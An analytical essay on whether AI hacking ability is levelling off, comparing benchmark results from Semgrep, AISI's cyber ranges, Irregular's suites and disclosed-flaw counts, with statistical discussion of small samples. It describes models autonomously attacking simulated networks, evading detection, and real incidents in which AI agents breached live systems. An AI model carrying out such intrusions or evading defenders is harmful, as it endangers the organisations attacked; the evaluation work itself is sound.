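In August 2026 Semgrep tested Mythos, other frontier models and open-weight models on 144 real access-control flaws, which let users reach data that isn't theirs. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gives the share of flaws each model found and the share of its reports that were correct. The table shows some of these results.

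| Model | Flaws found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% |

Mythos's low score doesn't show that it is a weak model. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored those results by a different method. Changing only the surrounding system changed the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found by a factor of 6.5, more than any gap between models in the table.

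Excluding Mythos, the best frontier model found over 50% more flaws than the best open-weight model. Yet Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's cheaper Luna beat Sol. This uneven pattern is what Fort means by a jagged frontier, and it is hard to reconcile with either steady improvement or a clear plateau. Semgrep sells a competing system. The flaws were also all of one type, so the ranking could easily change for memory errors.

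*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) likewise found that smaller models did better when given extra context from the source code, and that cheap models sometimes caught flaws that more expensive set-ups missed. Running several cheap models can therefore be worthwhile even if a frontier model is better on average.

### Counting disclosed flaws

Another approach is to count the flaws people find in real software. Epoch AI tracked newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 organisations, including some that had used Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise was even sharper for the browser Firefox. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos.

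These numbers could reflect a leap in ability or a leap in effort. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. The delay before flaws enter public records also makes the timing less certain. Separating the two explanations would require running an older model on the same version of Firefox, with the same budget and the same people checking the results, and nobody has published that comparison.

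AISLE uses public counts to argue the opposite. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort notes that AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with finding three FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle. In an April release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE was credited with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of those five. Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, but not at writing exploits.

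Credits depend on where each company looked and how hard, and Fort acknowledges that Anthropic may not have searched all of OpenSSL. Credits also don't show what small models can do by themselves. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE's commercial system combines proprietary models with open ones that AISLE has trained further on its own security expertise. AISLE's record is good evidence that a company can compete without Mythos, but much weaker evidence that the choice of model hardly matters.

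### The single flaw in curl

Sceptics often cite curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026 its developers received a report from a Mythos Preview scan that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but they accepted only one, of low severity. Other AI tools had already led to many fixes in curl, and lead developer Daniel Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools.

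Mythos Preview may have reached its limit when it found only one low-severity flaw in curl, since later fixes show that there was much more to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one from 2001 that was in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced fixes for 22 more, including one of high severity, a rating that curl had given only twice since 2021. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

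The May scan missed a lot, but that doesn't show that older or smaller models would have done better. It was a single exercise of unknown cost, whereas the later flaws were found by many researchers, some of whom probably had newer models. Fort says AISLE found six of them after the Mythos scan, also in one scan. This is the closest to a direct comparison on curl, and it favours AISLE's system. But the two scans may have used very different amounts of compute, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the model.

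A later scan shows how much a false-alarm rate depends on what counts as a false alarm. In November a free Anthropic service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the developers confirmed five of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards. So 11% of the reports identified a confirmed vulnerability, but 91% pointed to a real defect. Curl had also recently tightened its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some reports that it rejected in November might have counted as vulnerabilities in May, even with the same models and code.

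### Finding improves less clearly than exploiting

Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. Anthropic's results show a similar contrast. In one of its tests, models search open-source projects for flaws and try to cause the worst crash they can. Mythos Preview caused some kind of crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is about twice the odds. In another test, models try to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

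The two tests used different older models. Some of the open-source projects may also have no flaw that can cause a crash, which would make the first gap look smaller than it is. But the difference is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. It also fits the results of the exploit benchmarks, where Mythos Preview was far ahead of models that could trigger many of the same flaws.

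Some evidence also points to a real gain in finding flaws. XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, found it substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. Mythos Preview also beat GPT-5.5 when both had only the code to work from. XBOW's benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check how much of the gap depends on its tasks.

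Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Part of the reason may be its skill at exploits, since a model that can exploit a suspected flaw has shown that the flaw is real. A test that counts only how many known flaws a model recognises would not measure this advantage. The advantage could matter a great deal in practice, because people can now generate reports much faster than maintainers can check them. Curl's developers were so overloaded that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July.

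## What do simulated networks leave out?

Besides finding a flaw and building an exploit, an intruder has to move between machines, work out which systems matter and recover from mistakes, perhaps while a security team is looking for them. Cyber ranges test this longer process. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI started building them because public CTF tasks were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Ghanem described ranges with varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. But "The Last Ones", the range behind many of AISI's best-known results, has no defensive tools.

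### What the ranges contain

"The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Both ranges give the model network access from the start and contain a chain of weaknesses planted by the designers.

CAISI adds that nobody defends "The Last Ones" and that the model pays no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts.

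The 32 steps also vary a lot in length. In an earlier study, AISI estimated that the whole attack would take an expert 14 hours (its later estimate is 20), and that the best run at the time, which reached step 22, had completed about 6 hours of that work. On those figures, the first 22 steps average about 16 minutes each and the last ten about 48 minutes. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps would take an expert about 4.6 hours, and the leading US models' average of 28.5 steps about 11.2 hours. The US models therefore got 1.7 times as far measured in steps, but 2.4 times as far measured in expert hours. Time for a human isn't the same as difficulty for a model, but counting steps probably makes the gap look too small.

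### Which models benefit from the omissions?

Weak security in simulated networks helps trailing models most, because a frontier model could have coped with stronger security. Four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones" by July 2026. As more models finish this range, it becomes another test too easy to separate them.

A planted route probably has a similar effect. It guarantees that a way in exists, and well-known techniques may be enough to follow it. On ExploitBench, models performed much more similarly on the early stages of an attack than on the later ones, which required more invention. A range that mostly requires familiar techniques could therefore understate the frontier models' lead.

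A range that starts the model inside the network leaves out the break-in stage of the attack. Suppose a trailing model breaks in 10% of the time and, once inside, reaches the goal 50% of the time. A frontier model breaks in 50% of the time and then reaches the goal 65% of the time. The range will show scores of 50% and 65%, but the models succeed at the full attack 5% and about 33% of the time. If both models were equally good at breaking in, the range would give the right ratio between their success rates. The range is also a fair test of what the models could do for an attacker who already has access, for example through an accomplice.

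### Long chains and second chances

The length of a range affects the gap in a different way. If a model has a chance p of completing each step, and one failure ends the run, its chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ

The table compares a model that completes each step 95% of the time with one that does so 99% of the time.

| Steps in the chain | 95% per step | 99% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
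| 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 7 | 70% | 93% | 23 points |
| 32 | 19% | 72% | 53 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 36 points |

A difference of 4 percentage points in the success rate on each step becomes a difference of 53 points in the chance of completing a range as long as "The Last Ones". The larger gap is real for an attacker who needs every step to work. But a small improvement in reliability can look like a breakthrough, which could hide a plateau in the underlying skills.

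Kimi K3's results suggest that the formula is too simple. One completion in ten attempts implies a success rate of about 93% per step, and a model with that rate would complete 12 steps on average, but Kimi K3 averaged 17. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a completion rate precisely, so chance may explain the mismatch, but it could also mean that a few hard steps cause most of the failures. GLM-5.2's results also suggest this, since it kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If a few steps do cause most failures, a model's score on the range depends heavily on whether it has the particular skills those steps require.

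The formula also leaves out retries. A model that fails a step in an unguarded range can usually try again until it runs out of tokens. If each model gets two independent tries at every step, the 95% model succeeds at 99.75% of steps and completes the 32-step range 92% of the time. The 99% model completes it 99.7% of the time, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 53 points to about 7.

A failed attempt may alert defenders, who can then stop the attacker from trying again. A simulated network without defenders therefore raises the scores of models that make more mistakes. If those are the trailing models, their scores move closer to the leaders' and create a false plateau.

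The number of actions also affects the chance of discovery. On Cybench, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, while GPT-5.5 averaged 21. If each call carried a 1% chance of discovery, GPT-5.5 would have about an 81% chance of staying hidden through 21 calls, and DeepSeek V4 Flash would have about a 23% chance through 145. The real difference would depend on what the calls did, since many never touch the target.

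Frontier models can also be easy to detect. They gain the most from large token budgets, and some of that gain may come from long periods of trial and error that a security team would interrupt. On Irregular's short exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on network attacks but about the same on evasion. If newer models are getting better at attacking networks but not at staying hidden, tests on a simulated network without defenders will exaggerate their progress.

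### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from Zero Energy, a range that fixes some of these problems. The range's stated aim is to test whether a model can find its own route through a company network when the designers haven't planted one.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zorz reports that the corporate, management and research systems are separate, that administrators have a dedicated workstation, and that the machines run automated protection software. AISI told the models to take control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

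| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per success | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | – | $429 | $168 |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI says both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, a kind of original research it had not seen in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

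The five hours in that headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, about a third of the median. Some coverage compared it with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) argues that the time needed to build a test doesn't show how long human attackers would need to pass it.

### One test, a huge gap and a tie

Zero Energy produced the largest possible gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, but no gap between the two Astra models. Both results come from scoring a single goal as pass or fail. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail every time if it were much worse at everything, or if it were nearly as good but couldn't make one discovery the attack depends on. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

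The tie is also consistent with a large difference. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would still win all 11 runs about one time in twelve.

GPT-6 Astra did take 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost 2.6 times as much. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, the models' pass rates would also have differed clearly. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have become failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would still have succeeded.

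These are differences in efficiency, and they partly reflect how fast OpenAI ran each model and what it charged. But speed could matter a lot on a guarded network, where defenders have less time to notice an intruder who finishes a day earlier.

### How much do Zero Energy's caveats matter?

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. The range had no security team or AI system responding to attacks, and its software updates dated from before September 2026. AISI also had to turn off one Windows protection because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines.

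The simulated network is smaller than most real ones and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. This gives an attacker less to search, but also fewer weaknesses to exploit. Zorz notes that AISI considers such a network unusual today, so the results may not carry over directly to a typical company.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold inside the network, so the runs can't show whether the Astra models could have broken in from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

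The error matters less for the comparison between generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the unintended help. Correcting the error could make the generations harder to tell apart. If the outer defences had stopped all three models, they would all have scored zero, and the test would have shown no progress.

Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", which could explain why their results for GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict. Irregular's September assessment concluded that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the model could get through Zero Energy, a hardened network, every time. Irregular tests real products, while Zero Energy had a missing protection and an accidental foothold.

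The word "hardened" also matters for OpenAI's safety policy. One way for a model to reach the policy's "Critical" level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, and AISI says Zero Energy supports OpenAI's later decision to apply it. The results are strong evidence that the models can devise new attacks, but weaker evidence that they can carry them out against hardened targets, because most well-protected organisations would also have people watching the network.

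### Adding an opponent

Several studies have included defenders in their tests. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), tested models in attack-and-defence contests, where each side protects its own flawed services while attacking its opponent's. The models succeeded 20–40% of the time, compared with about 70% on tests of security knowledge.

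The opponents do not account for the whole drop, because the contests also require many practical steps, while the knowledge tests consist of questions. Models also scored only 22% on a set of robotics tasks without opponents, which Sanz-Gómez and colleagues class as ordinary CTF puzzles. The benchmark dates from October 2025, before the large jumps of 2026, so its percentages are of little use for judging current models. It does show that a high score on a knowledge test is a poor guide to performance in a contest. Contest results also varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the pairing of model and scaffold, so they may not rank the models themselves correctly.

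In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders, which gives a cleaner comparison. The defenders could fix weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

| Network | Attacker's result, no defender | Attacker's result, AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Test network with 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
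| Test network with 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13 |

On the company network, the defender also slowed the attack by a factor of three. These effects are large, but the results for the test networks come from the most effective of three ways to deploy the defenders, and attacks on those networks had a one-hour limit. A defender that holds out for an hour might not hold out for the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges.

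The experiment also compared a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with alias2-mini, a small model from one of those companies. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured none of the flags on the test networks and one of 27 in another lab. As a defender on the test networks, it stopped as many attacks as Opus 4.6 and finished its first round of fixes in 3–5 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took 4–15 minutes.

A study that tested only defence on those networks would have found a plateau between two models that differed widely in attacking ability. The models did not tie at defence on every network. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but made serious mistakes in its response, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines against it, as many as with no defender.

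Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful for longer because the defenders improve along with the attackers. This helps keep scores away from the ceiling but makes them a misleading record of progress. If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the attackers' success rate stays flat, creating a false plateau. To compare generations of attackers, an evaluator has to keep the defender the same.

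The defended runs don't show whether defence widens or narrows the gap between strong and weak attackers. On the test networks, alias2-mini scored zero even without a defender, so adding one could not have lowered its score.

### Do simulations overstate danger or understate the frontier's lead?

Ranges without defenders probably overstate how dangerous a model is. AISI accepts that Zero Energy can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defenders, some attacks that had always worked stopped working altogether.

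But AI systems have also broken into real organisations. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, cites a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. An AI system did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached its live systems through thousands of separate actions. These cases show that AI attacks can succeed outside simulations, but not how often, because failed attacks seldom become public.

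Some of these omissions make the models look weaker. Zero Energy had no internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that an earlier cyber test allowed it because real attackers have it. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could also improve on the Zero Energy results, which AISI describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress at the frontier already changes the risks for every organisation. That seems reasonable despite the caveats, because many organisations are less well protected than the simulated company.

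Simulated networks without defenders could overstate how dangerous models are and understate the frontier's lead. Suppose a trailing model completes an undefended simulation 60% of the time and a frontier model 90% of the time. If defenders would stop 90% of the trailing model's otherwise successful attacks but only half of the frontier model's, the success rates fall to 6% and 45%. The frontier model would then succeed 7.5 times as often as the trailing model, rather than 1.5 times.

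If defenders instead stopped 80% of both models' attacks, the success rates would be 12% and 18%. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 30 points to 6. Irregular's evasion scores make this case plausible for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although the scores come from a few short exercises.

"The Last Ones" is more likely to understate the frontier's lead when the models being compared are further apart in ability. Kimi K3 can sometimes complete it, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so Kimi K3 would probably fail Zero Energy too. AISI hasn't reported testing Kimi K3 or any other open-weight model on Zero Energy, and plans to test other developers' frontier models.

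## How can a real plateau be told from a false one?

When two models score about the same, an evaluator can change one feature of the test at a time and see whether the scores stay close. Each source of error would produce a different result, and evaluators have published checks for each one. One check for weak targets is *PACEbench*, whose exploitation tasks cover four types of scenario, including one that adds defences.

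| Possible reason for level scores | What should happen if it is right | Published check |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are too easy | A gap opens on harder tasks | Irregular's three suites, from short exercises to real products |
| Answers have leaked | A gap opens on tasks newer than the models' training data | OpenAI's test on 20 recent browser flaws |
| Budgets are too small or tools too poor | A gap opens as every model gets more tokens and better tools | AISI's cyber range runs with up to 100 million tokens |
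| The targets are weak | A gap opens on defended targets | The defended scenario in *PACEbench* |
| The models are about equally good | They stay level after all four changes | None of these covers all four |

The same changes can expose a hidden plateau. If a newer model is ahead only because it has seen the answers, its lead should disappear on fresh tasks. If it is ahead only because it had more tokens, the lead should disappear when both models get the same budget.

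But a change that removes one error can introduce another. Fresh tasks may also be harder than the old ones, and a harder test may be so hard that every model scores zero.

### Irregular's three suites

In September 2026 Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on three test suites that cover several of these checks at once. The easiest suite has 22 short exercises, each with a single goal.

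In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a model gets access to a real product, such as a phone, router or database, and a goal such as reading a protected file. Nobody has planted a flaw, and the model isn't told where to look. Reaching the goal reveals a hidden value, so a computer can check whether the model succeeded. Every model starts with the same access, tools and budget.

This design makes the targets realistic, but it also means nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language and how closely security researchers have already examined the product. It then checks its predictions against the models' results.

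Difficulty also changes over time, as companies update their products and flaws become public. Irregular therefore considers two models' results comparable only if they come from the same version of the suite and the same period. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in an earlier round, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and 34 of 226 (15%) on the September version. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% in September, which is 2.5 times Sol's score on the same version but almost four times Sol's earlier score.

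FrontierCyber's challenges also overlap, because the suite combines a range of systems with a range of goals. One newly found flaw might be enough to solve several challenges, so GPT-6 Astra's 52 extra successes may come from far fewer than 52 separate discoveries.

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* says the company studies real incidents, works out which decisions the attackers faced, and builds new simulated networks around similar decisions. Some scenarios include simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. The scenarios are private, which protects against leaks. Irregular acknowledges that the scenarios can't fully reproduce the complexity, defences and human behaviour of a real organisation. There were also only ten scenarios in September.

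The next table adds the earlier round, which also included GPT-5.5 on the short exercises. The FrontierCyber row gives the share of challenges solved, and the other rows give average success rates.

| Test | GPT-5.5, earlier round | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier round | GPT-5.6 Sol, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short exercises: network attacks | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
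| Short exercises: evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | – | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | – | 10% | 15% | 38% |

### Applying the checks

The short exercises were too easy to show most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On the long scenarios, the average success rate more than doubled. On FrontierCyber, it rose at every difficulty level except the highest, "Elite", where neither model solved anything. We would expect this pattern if the small gap on the short exercises was a ceiling effect.

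Leaked answers are unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's lead, because the scenarios are private and FrontierCyber is mainly meant to use products with no published solution. However, the suite also includes some older versions of products with known flaws, and Irregular doesn't report those results separately. GPT-6 Astra also had a large lead on OpenAI's test of recent flaws, which makes it even less likely that the model was relying on memorized answers.

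The evidence on budgets is weaker, because Irregular hasn't published scores at several token limits. But OpenAI reports that Irregular estimated each success to cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. So GPT-6 Astra didn't get its extra successes by using more tokens on each one. GPT-5.6 Sol might still do better with a larger budget, but in AISI's budget experiments, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones.

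The check for weak targets is only partly complete. FrontierCyber keeps many, but not all, of the products' normal defences. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser component after Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Challenges that penalise a model for triggering alerts are planned but not yet included.

GPT-6 Astra's lead might therefore be smaller where attackers have to stay hidden. Evasion is also the best candidate for a real plateau in these results, since three successive models scored between 51% and 56% on it. Those scores are far below 100%, and the tasks are private. The tasks also seem to be solvable, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 short exercises at least once in the earlier round. GPT-6 Astra solved only 20, and the two it never solved must have been about evasion, since it averaged 100% on the other two skills.

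This is still weak evidence for a plateau, because few of the exercises test evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores on the short exercises also fell by 4 to 6 points between rounds, although the model was nominally the same, so a real improvement of that size could easily go unnoticed.

### A plateau that ended with the next model

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looked level on the short exercises partly because the exercises were too easy, but the models also seem close in ability. Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger across all three suites. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and its cost per success was similar or slightly lower.

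An evaluator with only those results could reasonably have concluded that hacking ability was levelling off, even after trying harder tasks on real products. GPT-6 Astra then more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on both of the harder suites. So if two models still score about the same after all four changes, that shows only that the newer one is no better. To show that hacking ability has levelled off, an evaluator would need the same result across several generations of models, preferably from more than one developer.

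### Zeros at the top

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of FrontierCyber's seven Elite challenges, but the two models could still differ greatly in ability. Suppose the challenges are independent, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a 2% chance of solving each one while GPT-6 Astra had a 20% chance. Both models would then score zero almost one time in five. Even a model with a 35% chance on each challenge would fail all seven about one time in twenty.

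The challenges may also be impossible. FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, so nobody can be sure that every product has a weakness that would let a model reach the goal. The Elite label is also a prediction, and Irregular's other labels didn't match the order of difficulty for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unlike the zeros, partial results could show that one model came much closer to the goal than the other. Irregular does record when a model finds a real flaw or gets part of the way to the goal, but its published comparison of the two models doesn't give these results for the Elite group.

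The zeros also don't show that progress has stopped at this level. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular reported that no model had solved any part of its new scenario suite, which seems to have been an early form of CyScenarioBench. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had solved nine of ten at least once.

In other tests, led by experts, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could build complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Irregular's finding of no success against fully hardened targets, because the two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

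### How much could be luck?

Small samples can hide a real gap between models or create a false one. For example, AISI ran each model ten times on its range "The Last Ones", and Mythos Preview succeeded in six runs and GPT-5.5 in three.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that luck alone would split the successes at least this unevenly. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 31,060 of them, Mythos Preview gets six or more successes, and in another 31,060, GPT-5.5 does. The two-sided probability is therefore

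p = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05, so this one is far from significant. The models could still differ in ability. If their true success rates were 60% and 30%, ten runs each would produce a significant difference only about one time in eight. The weaker model would tie or beat the stronger one about as often.

Two equally capable models can also get different scores by chance. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their success counts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

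An evaluator would need nearly 50 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 30%. One run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so at that price the runs would cost a little over $4,000 per model. Some models cost more, but money alone doesn't explain why evaluators stop at ten runs when the comparison matters.

The seven Elite challenges are even less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, so GPT-6 Astra would have had to solve five for the difference to be significant. On CyScenarioBench, the difference in the number of scenarios solved at least once (nine of ten against six of ten) isn't significant either, with p about 0.30. The average success rates of 59% and 27% are more informative because they include repeated attempts, but repeating the same ten scenarios doesn't replace testing on more scenarios.

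FrontierCyber's overall result is much stronger. If the models were equally good and the challenges independent, luck would produce a gap as large as 86 against 34 less than once in a million comparisons. The overlap between challenges weakens this somewhat, but luck would be a plausible explanation only if the overlap were extreme.

### What would show that two models are equal?

"No significant difference" can mean that two models are equally good, or that the test was too small to tell them apart. A confidence interval helps show which. For the six-to-three result, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 points in Mythos Preview's, so the data are compatible with no gap or a very large one.

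Evaluators who want to show that two models are equal need an equivalence test. No finite number of runs can prove exact equality, so they must choose a margin beforehand, which is the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. The test has to rule out a lead larger than the margin for either model. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin.

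Demonstrating equivalence takes a lot of data. If two models each succeed half the time and the equivalence margin is 10 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. With a margin of 20 points, about 110 runs of each would be enough. If each model succeeded in five of ten runs, the tie would show very little, because the interval for the difference between them would still extend about 37 points in both directions.

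Hundreds of runs on one cyber range would show only that the models perform equally well on that range. A claim about general hacking ability needs many different tasks. *CyberGym* has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, enough to estimate a difference precisely. If two models both scored about 83%, the 90% interval for the difference would be only about 2 points either way.

But a large sample doesn't fix a test that is too easy. A model that scores 99.5% has about ten times the odds of success of one that scores 95%. Their scores are less than 5 points apart, so they could pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin despite differing greatly in ability. A margin based on the ratio of their odds would avoid this problem, as long as the evaluator knows the highest reachable score.

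### When extra ability stops being useful

Even if hacking ability keeps rising, its value to attackers may level off because weaker models are already good enough against most targets. In the following invented example, most targets have weak defences.

| Defences | Share of all targets | Trailing model succeeds | Frontier model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Moderate | 15% | 20% | 80% |
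| Strong | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| All targets | 100% | 75% | 92% |

A criminal who will attack anyone gains fairly little from the frontier model, because the trailing model already succeeds 75% of the time and the criminal can try another target after a failure. A state that wants to break into one particular well-defended organisation has a one in five chance with the frontier model, up from zero with the trailing one. A model's usefulness can therefore level off for one attacker while it keeps rising for another.

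Company policies may track only one of these groups. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the "Critical" level. One is that a model can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model could get much closer to meeting this condition without becoming much more useful for ordinary crime.

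Extra speed can also stop being useful. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a working attack about five hours after a software project added a fix to its public code. The project released the repaired version four days after the fix. A model that needed one hour would have given an attacker only a few more hours, while one that needed a week would have been too late to attack anyone who updated promptly.

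Public evidence about usefulness is sparse. *BountyBench* (2025) comes close to measuring it with 40 tasks for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. An ordinary score counts all 40 equally, although the largest reward is about 3,000 times the smallest. The number of tasks a model solves could therefore rise much faster or more slowly than their total value. But a reward is what a company will pay for a report, which may be very different from what a criminal could earn from the flaw.

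How much a better model helps also depends on the attacker's skill. Irregular expects novices to rely on models for planning and troubleshooting, and experts to use them mainly to work faster. This difference matters for trailing models, which may handle individual steps better than whole operations. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did best on the short exercises in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A full operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. An expert could use GLM-5.2 for the steps it does well and handle the rest, so a better model might add little. A novice may get almost nothing from a model until it can run the whole operation, and then benefit greatly.

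The argument that weaker models are already good enough also assumes that targets stay weak. Defenders are using AI to find and fix flaws too, as the long list of repairs to curl shows. If they fix the flaws that weaker models can find, attackers will need better models to get the same results. Organisations that never install the updates would remain easy targets, so this effect could be strong for large technology companies and almost absent elsewhere.

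Sanabria's claim that criminals have little need for zero-days is consistent with a plateau in usefulness, but it concerns their incentives and doesn't measure what they gain from AI. Reports of real AI-run attacks neither establish such a plateau nor rule it out, because they don't show whether a weaker model would have succeeded against the same victims. AISI says it is unclear from its results how well the models' abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

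A controlled trial could measure usefulness more directly by giving some participants a trailing model and others a frontier model, then comparing what they achieve against the same targets. It would need both novices and experts, and targets with different levels of defence.
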